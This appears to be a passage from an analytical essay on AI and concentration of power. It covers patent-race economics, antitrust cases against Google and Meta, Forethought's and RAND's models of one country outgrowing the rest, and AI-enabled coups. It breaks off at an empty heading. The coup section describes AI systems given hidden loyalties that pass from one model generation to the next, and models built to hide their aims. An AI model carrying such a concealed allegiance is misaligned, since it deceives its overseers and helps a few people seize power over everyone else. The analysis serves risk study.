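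Liebowitz and Margolis convincingly defend markets against the charge of picking bad products by accident, but their argument is much less reassuring about dominance. VHS took almost the whole market once it was clearly ahead, and a company that wins by being better can likewise become very hard to remove. They also count an outcome as efficient if organising all the buyers to switch would cost more than the switch is worth. But that cost helps protect the winner, which matters if the concern is power.

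### Whether a monopolist outspends its challengers

A leader that can't rely on feedback can still try to invent the next product first. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will often spend more on that effort than a newcomer will.

Suppose a product costs nothing to make and sells at a price *P* = 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity sold. A monopolist earns a profit of *Q*(1 − *Q*), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when *Q* is 1/2. Now suppose a rival patents an equally good product and enters. In Cournot competition, each company chooses how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given. If the rival sells *r*, the first company earns *q*(1 − *q* − *r*) from selling *q*, and its best choice is *q* = (1 − *r*)/2. The rival reasons the same way, so each sells 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

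| | Profit with the patent | Profit if the other gets it | Value of the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist | 1/4 | 1/9 | 5/36 |
| Rival | 1/9 | 0 | 4/36 |

The monopolist can therefore outbid the rival and doesn't need to use the patent, because a second product that is no better than the first adds nothing to its profit. The difference of 1/36 arises because two competing companies earn less between them (8/36) than a monopolist alone (9/36). Competition lowers the price, so some of the profit goes to customers, and the monopolist pays to prevent that.

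A later survey, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), lists the assumptions behind this result. The company that spends the most must be nearly certain to get the patent, there must be no other way into the market, and the two companies must be unable to strike a deal. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that if companies can sell patents, newcomers who are better at research will win the race. The monopoly could still survive by buying its challengers, unless competition law stopped it. In the example, the newcomer would earn 4/36 by entering and the monopolist would pay up to 5/36 to keep it out, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between.

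Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by assuming that spending more on research raises a company's chance of making a discovery but never guarantees it. The result also depends on how radical the discovery is. Suppose the monopolist earns 1/4 from the old product, and the discovery will make that product worthless and earn 1/2 for whoever makes it. A challenger who succeeds gains 1/2. A monopolist who succeeds also gains 1/2 if the challenger would otherwise have made the discovery, but only 1/4 if the challenger would have failed, because the monopolist would have kept earning 1/4 from the old product.

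If the challenger has a 10% chance of succeeding this year, being sure to get there first gains the monopolist 1/4 if the challenger would have failed and 1/2 if it would have succeeded, for an average of 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.275. It is worth 0.5 to the challenger, which therefore has more reason to invest and, on Reinganum's account, will make the discovery more often than not. If the two companies were instead bidding for a patent that one of them was certain to get, the monopolist would earn nothing if it lost, so both would value the patent at 1/2. The challenger's stronger incentive depends on the innovation being both uncertain and radical.

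Reinganum also modelled a long series of radical innovations and found that each winner holds a monopoly only until a more inventive challenger displaces it. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism this way in 1942 and called the process creative destruction. A market like this may have a monopolist at every moment without any of them being permanent.

Gilbert's survey shows how easily these results can change. If the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, a monopolist may invest more than twice as much as a challenger, even when research is uncertain. Reinganum's model also leaves out experience, so a company that has worked on a problem for ten years is no more likely to solve it tomorrow than one that started today. In some models where experience counts and success is predictable, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, and the leader then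 doesn't have to hurry. When discoveries are uncertain, followers have a better chance of catching up, especially if the leader relies on what it already knows and cuts its spending.

Some evidence supports the distinction between radical and minor improvements. Henderson (1993) studied the makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which positions the patterns that manufacturers print on chips, and found that established companies invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as the theory predicts. She also discusses another reason established companies might fail when technology changes radically, which is that they become complacent and set in their ways.

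### How dominant companies have fared

Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil around 1880. By 1911 its share was closer to two-thirds, partly because new oil fields in Texas had helped competitors such as Gulf and Texaco get started. The Supreme Court still upheld an order to break it up that year, because Chief Justice Edward White inferred from the company's history of takeovers and its treatment of rivals that it had intended to shut others out of the trade.

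IBM supplied around 70% of America's mainframe computers when the Department of Justice sued it in 1969. The department dropped the case as "without merit" in 1982. By then smaller computers were taking some of IBM's business, and IBM had just launched a personal computer with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers copied the machine, and most of the profits from personal computers went to Intel and Microsoft. IBM still dominated mainframes, but they were no longer the most important part of the industry. The lawsuit may have helped competition, since IBM started to price its software separately while under government pressure, which gave independent software companies room to grow.

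In 2025 the American judge Amit Mehta had to decide how much weight to give to new competition when choosing remedies against Google. He had already found that Google illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. In September he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its data with competitors. Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) reports that he thought AI chatbots weren't yet close to replacing search but "may yet prove to be game changers". He also acknowledged that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered the market. He explained in December, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), that the remedies were partly meant to stop Google from extending its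 dominance to generative AI.

The figures available at the time gave mixed evidence on whether AI would weaken Google's search monopoly. According to Fortune (2025), an Apple executive testified that searches through the company's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, yet Alphabet, Google's parent company, increased its search revenue by 11% in the first half of 2025. *US judge bets AI arms race will displace Google search monopoly* (Vasant, 2025) quotes Mehta's remark that AI may someday change search fundamentally, "but not anytime soon". Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that Google is exceptionally well placed to use its search monopoly to dominate generative AI too.

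The other judge, James Boasberg, ruled in November that the Federal Trade Commission had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly in social networking. The commission had argued that Meta protected its position by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, much as the monopolist in the example would buy the newcomer's patent. Boasberg held that the commission had to prove a current monopoly, regardless of Meta's past position. He found that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, since friends' posts take up only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram.

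Meta's case is better evidence than Google's that dominance fades, because TikTok had already won hundreds of millions of users, whereas in Google's case Mehta was relying largely on competition that might come later. But these four companies are a biased sample, because governments tend to sue companies near the height of their power, when they are more likely to decline than to rise further. Decline can also take decades, as it did for Standard Oil and IBM. And in all four cases, challengers could raise money, hire staff and sell to the public without the dominant company's permission. An actor with power over the banks and the police as well as a market could have stopped them.

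### The AI industry in late 2026

Leads among AI models have been short. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the top score in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it that November, and by September 2026 OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra. However, the lead has passed between a few very rich companies, which doesn't show that a newcomer could join them.

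Open-weight models help newcomers to some extent. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. The real gap may be larger because companies also have unreleased models. Developers can also stop publishing their parameters at any time.

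The companies that supply AI developers are in a stronger position. NVIDIA leads in chips and TSMC in manufacturing them. A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and TSMC has learned from making more of these chips than anyone else. Programmers have spent years writing software for NVIDIA's chips, which makes switching expensive, whereas most business customers can change AI models much more easily. Stead and Hobbs point out that businesses and governments could also come to depend on whoever controls AI infrastructure, who could then dictate terms to them.

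No company controls every stage of AI production, which limits what any of them can do. NVIDIA needs TSMC to make its chips, and Google and Amazon design their own chips as well as buying NVIDIA's. But some of the companies are also tied by investment. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a developer's supplier of computing power may also be one of its owners.

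The theory of patent races suggests watching whether AI progress becomes more predictable. At present, a good model can quickly become obsolete, so a leader has little existing profit to protect and almost as much reason as a challenger to build the next one. New ideas are also hard to predict, which gives challengers a chance. If AI systems took over most of the research, the number of chips a company could afford might determine its progress much more reliably. The contest would then look more like Gilbert and Newbery's auction, where the company with the most to gain from winning outspends the rest.

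### AGI and the size of companies

Companies have so far been unable to grow without limit, even where economies of scale are large. One reason is that people are hard to coordinate. Ten employees form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and the people in any pair may misunderstand each other or want different things. As a company grows, its managers therefore have to spend more of their time on supervision, reporting and office politics.

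In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that AGI could remove most of this obstacle. If all of a company's workers were AGIs that faithfully tried to do what the chief executive wanted, their interests would not conflict and nobody would need to check whether they were shirking. The company could keep growing long after one staffed by humans would have stopped. Considering only efficiency, Wei Dai sees no reason to stop short of having copies of one AGI control the whole economy. He thinks some countries might realise this, nationalise everything under a single AGI, and then outcompete countries that refused.

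Coordination costs can limit how large a company can profitably grow. Suppose each worker produces 100, the company has fixed costs of 10,000, and each worker loses 0.01 to coordination for every worker in the company. With 1,000 workers, fixed costs and coordination costs are each 10 per worker, which leaves 80, the most per worker that the company can achieve at any size. With 10,000 workers, coordination costs alone would use up everything they produced.

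If AGI removed the coordination costs, a company with 1,000 workers would make 90 per worker, one with 10,000 would make 99, and one with 100,000 would make 99.9. Bigger would always be better, as Wei Dai says, but the largest company would have an advantage of less than 1% over one a tenth of its size. A good idea or a loyal group of customers could easily make up for that. Removing the limit on size leads to a single winner only if economies of scale remain large even for enormous companies. Network effects might keep them large, and so might AI research, if one discovery can improve every worker in the company at once.

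AGI could also make it cheaper for separate companies to deal with one another. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because it is often cheaper to give an employee instructions than to negotiate a contract for every task. If AI systems could negotiate, monitor and enforce contracts at almost no cost, small companies might cooperate as smoothly as the departments of a big one. This would weaken the case for one giant company, but it might also make it easier for the small ones to fix prices.

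Wei Dai's argument assumes that the AGIs share the chief executive's aims. If they had a hidden flaw, all of them would probably have it, and there would be no independent colleague to notice. Even with shared aims, they would still have to find out what millions of customers wanted and what was happening in thousands of places, though they might pass that information on more honestly than human managers do. Many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and the Soviet economy proved them wrong.

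Even if central control were the most efficient way to run an economy, it might not spread to every country. Unlike an inefficient company, which goes bankrupt, an inefficient country usually survives, and its voters may care more about keeping control of their government than about growing as fast as possible. They could regret that choice later if the centralised countries became so much richer that they could dictate terms to everyone else.

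## Whether a country or bloc could outgrow all its rivals

A country could gain the power to dictate terms without conquering anyone if its economy became far larger than all the others combined. Ordinary growth doesn't produce such a gap. If America's output is eight times Britain's and both double every 30 years, it will still be eight times Britain's a century from now. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AI could change this by making large economies grow faster than small ones. He considers only economics, not military force.

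### Growth that feeds on itself

A company can build a second factory in a year or two, but it also needs a second workforce, which it can't manufacture. If AI systems and robots could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output, and so on.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives rough figures for how fast automated industry might grow. A robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it would earn back its price in less than six months, and its owner could buy another. Factories would multiply more slowly. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were doing so at any time, their number would double about every two and a half years. Forethought acknowledges that most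 economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Doubling every two and a half years would still be exponential growth, and two economies that both did it would keep their relative sizes. Davidson's argument needs superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. He represents it with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is an economy's output at the start, and *t* is the number of years since then. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. With *k* = 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%.

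| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The larger economy would become infinite in year 50, so the equation must stop being true before then. The smaller economy reaches size 2 in that year, which is where the larger one began. It follows the same path, always 50 years behind. The ratio between their sizes grows because each year of delay makes a larger proportional difference as growth speeds up.

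A modest economic lead can become much larger if growth speeds up. At a growth rate of 3% a year, a country whose output is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both countries later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, and the leader gets there 14 years earlier, its output will double seven times before the rival reaches that stage. The leader's economy will then be 128 times as large as its rival's.

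The larger economy wins in this example because both have the same *k*. If the smaller one had a *k* of 0.03, it would reach size 10 by year 30, when the larger one would have reached only 5. Countries might differ in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian governments might reinvest more of their output, or care less about environmental rules, and so build up industry faster than democracies.

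### Half of the world's output

The equation treats each economy as growing alone. Countries that trade freely can use each other's machines and ideas, so they grow more like a single large economy. America produces about a quarter of the world's output. Suppose it has size 1, the rest of the world trades as a bloc of size 3, and *k* is still 0.01. After 30 years America has grown to 1.4 and the bloc to 30, so America's share has fallen from 25% to less than 5%.

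A country that wanted to outgrow everyone else would therefore need more than half of the world's output before it stopped trading. Forethought thinks the leading country in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If America's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving America about 70% of the total. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain started with such a small share that it never came near half. China might pass half instead if advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. A group of countries could also do it together if they stayed united, and America and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

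Even a country with most of the world's output couldn't easily manage without trade. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on suppliers in many other countries. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A country with 60% of the total would then still have 60%, and could go on to outgrow the rest. But the leader might lose proportionally more than the others. If its output fell to a fifth and everyone else's only to a half, outputs of 60 and 40 would become 12 and 20, and the leader would no longer have a majority.

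The leader might accept a large loss if growth were already explosive. Output that has fallen to a third of its former level needs about 1.6 doublings to recover, which takes 19 months if it doubles every year and 48 years if it doubles every 30. The leader could also avoid most of the loss by cutting trade gradually, or by threatening to cut it unless the others accepted terms that preserved its lead. Forethought therefore doesn't consider self-sufficiency a serious obstacle, but this reasoning only applies to a country that can replace what it used to import.

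### Copying the leader

The objection that Forethought takes most seriously is diffusion, meaning that everyone else can copy the new technologies that the leader has to discover. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than America for long periods by adopting existing technologies.

AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how the model's performance rose with computing power. Forethought thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the output of one they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

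The leader's own companies would probably do a lot to spread its technology. Suppose American AI could show German workers how to raise a factory's output from 100 to 300. If only one American company sold such AI, it could charge almost the whole gain of 200. If several companies could each supply it at a cost of 10, competition would push the price towards 10 and the factory would keep about 190. In both cases the new machines would be in Germany. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen elsewhere, even if America has a big lead in AI. Those factories would then build the next generation of robots.

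Each of these sales could make America richer and still reduce its share of world output. Suppose America produces 60 and the rest of the world 40, and a set of deals adds 10 to each. America now has 70 out of 120, or 58%. If foreign companies also learn enough from the deals to produce another 10 on their own, its share drops to 54%. No company has a reason to turn down a profitable sale to protect America's share, so the government would have to forbid it. Businesses would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors, and many Americans would object to making friendly democracies poorer.

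Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized the state might attempt this, as the next section discusses. America and its allies might also attempt it against authoritarian countries, and their export controls on AI chips are a start. Forethought is less certain about this than about any other part of the argument, because nobody knows how fast technology would spread after AGI or how hard it would be to stop.

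Whether a leader could outgrow its rivals depends heavily on whether copying can speed up as much as invention. If followers are always six months behind, the leader's output is about 1.4 times theirs when output doubles every year, but 64 times theirs when it doubles every month. Human engineers who take a robot apart to copy it won't work any faster because AI designed it. They might not understand it at all, or might finish their copy after the leader had moved on to something better. Spies would have less to steal if AI systems did the research and few people knew the secrets.

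On the other hand, followers could use AI to copy as well. Copying should still be easier than inventing for equally good AI systems, since the copier starts with a finished product to examine. Diffusion is therefore a strong check while the leader sells its best systems abroad, or while a competitor offers something nearly as good. It becomes much weaker if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and they are far better than anyone else's. (Davidson also asks whether members of a winning bloc would fear that some of them might do the same to the rest, an objection that belongs with the later discussion of whether rivals keep one another in check.)

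### Resources in space

If technology does spread to other countries, the leader's advantage should eventually fade, because technology can't improve forever. Suppose one country produces 90% of the world's output thanks to better technology. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, the others can catch up.

A leading country or bloc could keep its rivals from catching up by claiming resources while it was ahead. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, solar power from less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts could raise humanity's energy use a hundredfold, which is between six and seven doublings. Far more energy is available in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Solar farms in space that captured 0.1% of the Sun's output, and turned a tenth of that into useful work, would raise energy use more than a billionfold.

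If the country with 90% of output also took 90% of this energy, its rivals could copy all of its technology and still have only the remaining 10% of the energy to run it on. Forethought concludes that a country could make a temporary lead permanent this way, even if its share of the new resources was no bigger than its share of output.

Space would increase the leader's share only if the race for it were winner-take-all. Otherwise, a country with 60% of output might launch 60% of the equipment and end up with 60% of the energy. It might get nearly all the energy if whoever arrived first could keep the others out. Forethought considers this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. Other countries would have a strong reason to act before the leader had claimed everything, and a later section covers whether they would.

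### A single company

The same reasoning applies to a company, but a company would start much further behind. In Forethought's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then control almost all the world's cognitive work. To produce more than half the world's output, it would also need more than half the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital before a competitor caught up with its AI.

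The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. If the capital doubled every three months, passing $400 trillion would take more than two years. Davidson expected it to double about once a year just after AGI, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that by the time it mattered, the company would have better AI than what is available just after AGI, which made the scenario more plausible.

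A company would be better than a country at refusing sales that gave away its technology, because one management would decide on all of them. But its government could tax it, break it up or seize its factories, and would have strong security reasons to do so as the company's industrial power grew. Forethought calls the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company could probably succeed only if the government helped it, or at least failed to act for many months.

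### The RAND model

Davidson's equation uses one number for the size of each economy, so it can't show which advantages strengthen the others. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a leader and a follower in more detail. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback within the economy keeps widening its lead until the follower has no feasible policy that would restore the balance. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and Sytsma leaves open whether it would bring political or military power.

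The model tracks four gaps between the two economies:

- The technology gap is the difference in how productive their AI systems and other methods are.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much work they get AI to do.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity they have for running AI.
- The capital gap is the difference in their other machines and buildings.

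The gaps are all logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means parity, 0.7 means a twofold advantage and 4.6 means a hundredfold one. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If the leader has twofold advantages in technology and deployment but no extra capital yet, its income per person is 2.6 times the follower's. Once investors have added enough capital to match those advantages, its income per person is 4 times the follower's.

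The leader begins with a temporary head start. After it ends, the gaps change each year as follows:

- Technology gap: *λx* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap
- Deployment gap: *λz* × deployment gap + *ρ* × technology gap
- Hardware gap: *λh* × hardware gap + *μ* × income gap

A negative *λ* means that a gap shrinks if nothing adds to it. For example, a *λx* of −0.14 means that followers copy fast enough to halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive *λx* represents an intelligence explosion, in which the technology gap widens by itself. *β* measures how much a country learns from using AI, *ρ* how much more people use AI when it improves, and *μ* how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

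Hardware binds when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first line.

If *λx* is negative, whether the lead grows depends on one of two conditions:

- When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if *βρ* > *λxλz*.
- When hardware binds, and capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows if *βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*).

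The left side of each condition measures how strongly two advantages reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly they fade. In the second condition, the leader must pay for more hardware before it can learn more. Slow investment in other capital delays growth in the income gap but, when hardware is plentiful, does not affect whether the lead grows.

### Three cases

Sytsma gives numbers for several imaginary futures. In each of the three below, *λx*, *λz* and *λh* all have the same value.

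| Case | Each *λ* | *β* | *ρ* | *μ* | Plentiful hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 |

In the "scaling wall" case, advantages fade quickly and do little to reinforce each other. The lead shrinks under both conditions, and the remaining gap halves every three or four years.

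In the "development flywheel" case, followers copy almost as fast, but the leader learns much more from using its AI. Suppose the technology gap is 1 and hardware is the limiting factor. The leader's extra income is enough to maintain a hardware gap of 1. Learning then adds 0.9 a year to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.2. The gaps eventually double about every four and a half years. Because they are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio between leader and follower. A twofold lead would become fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold after 13 or 14 years, without any intelligence explosion.

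Hardware is the limiting factor in the "stable gap" case, so the condition for a growing lead under plentiful hardware doesn't apply, even though the case meets it. With a technology gap of 1, the leader's extra income maintains a hardware gap of only 0.5. Learning adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap and copying removes 0.15, so the lead shrinks, eventually taking about 32 years to halve. People living through the first 20 years could find it hard to tell this slow decline from permanent dominance.

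Scarce hardware can therefore slow a leader down, as in the stable gap case. It can also protect the leader, as in the development flywheel case, where the leader can use its higher income to buy capacity that the follower can't afford.

### What happened in the simulations

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. The head start lasted between three months and two years, and he followed each run for 20 years. In about 20% of runs, the economies were on course to converge. In 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader reached a hundredfold income gap. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income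 was on average only about 30% higher.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% involved an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the others, the leader mainly reinvested its income in hardware. Only two depended solely on the flywheel between learning and deployment, because that flywheel usually runs short of hardware as it grows.

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The other, containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each strategy prevented within the 20 years.

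| Strategy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because the leader's technology keeps improving itself even with less hardware and less practice. Acting earlier helps somewhat. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of these cases when the follower began before the gap reached fivefold. Without an explosion, denial can break the loop between income, hardware and learning. But the 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs and includes some in which the follower merely delayed a hundredfold gap until after year 20.

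Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. When America restricts chip exports to China, the leader is denying the follower. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person could deny the leader only if it held a part of the supply chain that the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

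Sytsma sampled each parameter uniformly from a wide range. For *λx* the range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it lies above zero, where the lead always grows. The choice of range therefore accounts for most of the runs that didn't converge, and the 39% to 62% in these results is not an estimate of the chance of a hundredfold gap.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a positive *λx*, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who accepted the rest of the model should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time if they gave a positive *λx* a 10% chance, and about 70% of the time if they gave it a 90% chance.

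There is little evidence about which of them is right. For the bottom of the range, Sytsma used studies of how fast research results lose their value. For the top, he started from an estimate that automated research could make AI software improve several times faster, then assumed that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain as a gap after copying. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated doesn't show that *λx* is positive, because Anthropic's competitors may have accelerated just as much.

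The calculation for the top of the range also has a problem, because it implies a lead that no real economy could reach. If the leader's technology improves faster than the follower's by a fixed amount, the logarithmic gap widens by the same amount each year. A gap of 1 that widens by 0.5 a year reaches 6 after ten years, which is about a 400-fold advantage. But a *λx* of 0.5 makes the gap itself grow by a constant percentage, so it would reach 148 in the same time, and the ratio would be a number with 65 digits. Sytsma notes that followers might catch up faster as the gap widened, which would make the lead very large but finite instead of endlessly growing.

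The simulated range may also leave out fast diffusion. At −0.30, the fastest rate of copying in the simulations, followers need more than two years to halve the technology gap. Chinese developers have often matched American models in less than a year, though the rest of an economy usually changes more slowly than its AI models. Sytsma's model also has no trade in goods or AI services between the two economies, so it leaves out the sales that Forethought expects to spread the leader's technology.

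## How a small group could rule without needing other people

To stop its technology from spreading, a leading country's government would have to forbid sales that its companies and many of its voters want. A small group that had seized the state could ignore those companies and voters. Small groups have seized states many times, but afterwards they still needed soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce something to tax. Any of these people could refuse, strike, talk to a journalist or change sides.

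Most people obey most of the time, so this check works only when many refuse together. An army can punish one soldier who won't fire on a crowd, but it can't easily punish half its soldiers, so what each soldier does depends on what he expects the others to do.

### Why rulers share power and money

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains how a ruler's need for supporters affects what he gives them. His winning coalition is the group whose support he needs to stay in office. In a dictatorship it may be a few dozen generals and party bosses, and in a democracy it is millions of voters. The ruler has to treat them well enough that they won't join a rival.

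Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 a year and can choose his supporters from 100 people. A rival promises to divide the whole 100 among his own supporters in his first year. After that he will pay what the old ruler paid, but he will choose his supporters again, so anyone who helped him may lose their place. If the ruler needs ten supporters, one who deserts gets 10 in the first year and then has a 10% chance of a place in each later year. Over ten years, staying loyal is the better choice if the ruler pays each supporter at least 1.1 a year.

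| Supporters needed | Yearly pay for each | Total pay | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.58 | 53 | 47 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 18 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 89 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 10 | 90 |

A ruler who needs fewer supporters can keep more for himself, but he can keep everything only if he needs none. Cutting the number from ten to one lets him keep very little more, because the last supporter could still hand everything to a rival.

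Dictators have good reason to fear their supporters. In the political scientist Milan Svolik's data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds lost power by non-constitutional means, and insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. That is nearly half of all the dictators, far more than popular revolts removed. The threat from insiders gives the public only limited protection, since they often want power for themselves. A failed coup can make things worse, because dictators who survive one often take a lot of power from their remaining allies soon afterwards.

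Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when a mass revolt is the greater threat and become more autocratic when a coup is. If AI made revolts hopeless but the ruler still needed his generals, this theory would predict more autocracy. If he no longer needed the generals either, he would have no reason to share power with anybody.

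### How AI could replace supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a state without winning over many others. It is about AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

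The more people are involved in a coup plot, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is less than 1% if 100 people know, but 86% if only three do.

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce openly loyal to the head of an institution. This could happen without any plot. A head of state who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military systems to obey him, and the developers might train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority. In a crisis, officials might deploy the systems before anyone had resolved the question.

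AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary. Giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would currently take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. But if AI systems did the research, few people would be able to notice, and one generation of systems could pass its hidden loyalty on to the next. The company might later sell these systems to an army. Researchers have already built models that hide their aims, as a demonstration. Detection methods should also improve, although auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting, or too little access to its models and training data.

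The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading developers. Each developer could also restrict access internally, because it would have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities from the public and most of its staff. Its chief executive or a senior official might insist on an exemption from these restrictions. Today many researchers need the best models for their work, but a company that had automated its research could do without the researchers.

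These factors can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce obeyed only him could use it to create secret loyalties, and outsiders without comparable AI would struggle to find them.

### Different routes to power

How useful this would be depends on how a group tries to take over.

| Route | Who can stop it today | How AI could weaken this check |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Soldiers who refuse to take part, and units that intervene | Robots that obey one commander could replace soldiers |
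| Gradual dismantling of checks by an elected leader | Voters, judges, officials and election staff | Loyal AI systems could replace officials and watch opponents |
| A private group's own armed force | Employees who report it, and a government with time to react | AI could do the work quickly, with few people knowing |

More than 200 military coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. Mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

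An elected leader can remove checks on his power one at a time, and many of the steps may be legal. Forethought points out that governments rarely use some of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI workers, a leader could enforce every minor rule against his opponents and ignore his friends' offences. Since 1999, elected leaders have eroded democracy in 27 cases across 22 countries. In 20 of those cases, the leader left office before completing the change to authoritarian rule, most often because of an election. Letting a leader replace the people who run elections is therefore especially dangerous.

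A private army is the hardest of these to build today, because it takes many workers a long time and the government would notice. AI might remove the need for most of the workers, but not for factories, metal and electricity. So the company would first have to become an industrial giant, which is unlikely without the government's help or inaction, as discussed in the previous section.

Forethought's evidence is mostly illustrative scenarios and comparisons with past coups. No country has yet automated enough of its army or civil service to test them.

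### When the rich no longer need workers

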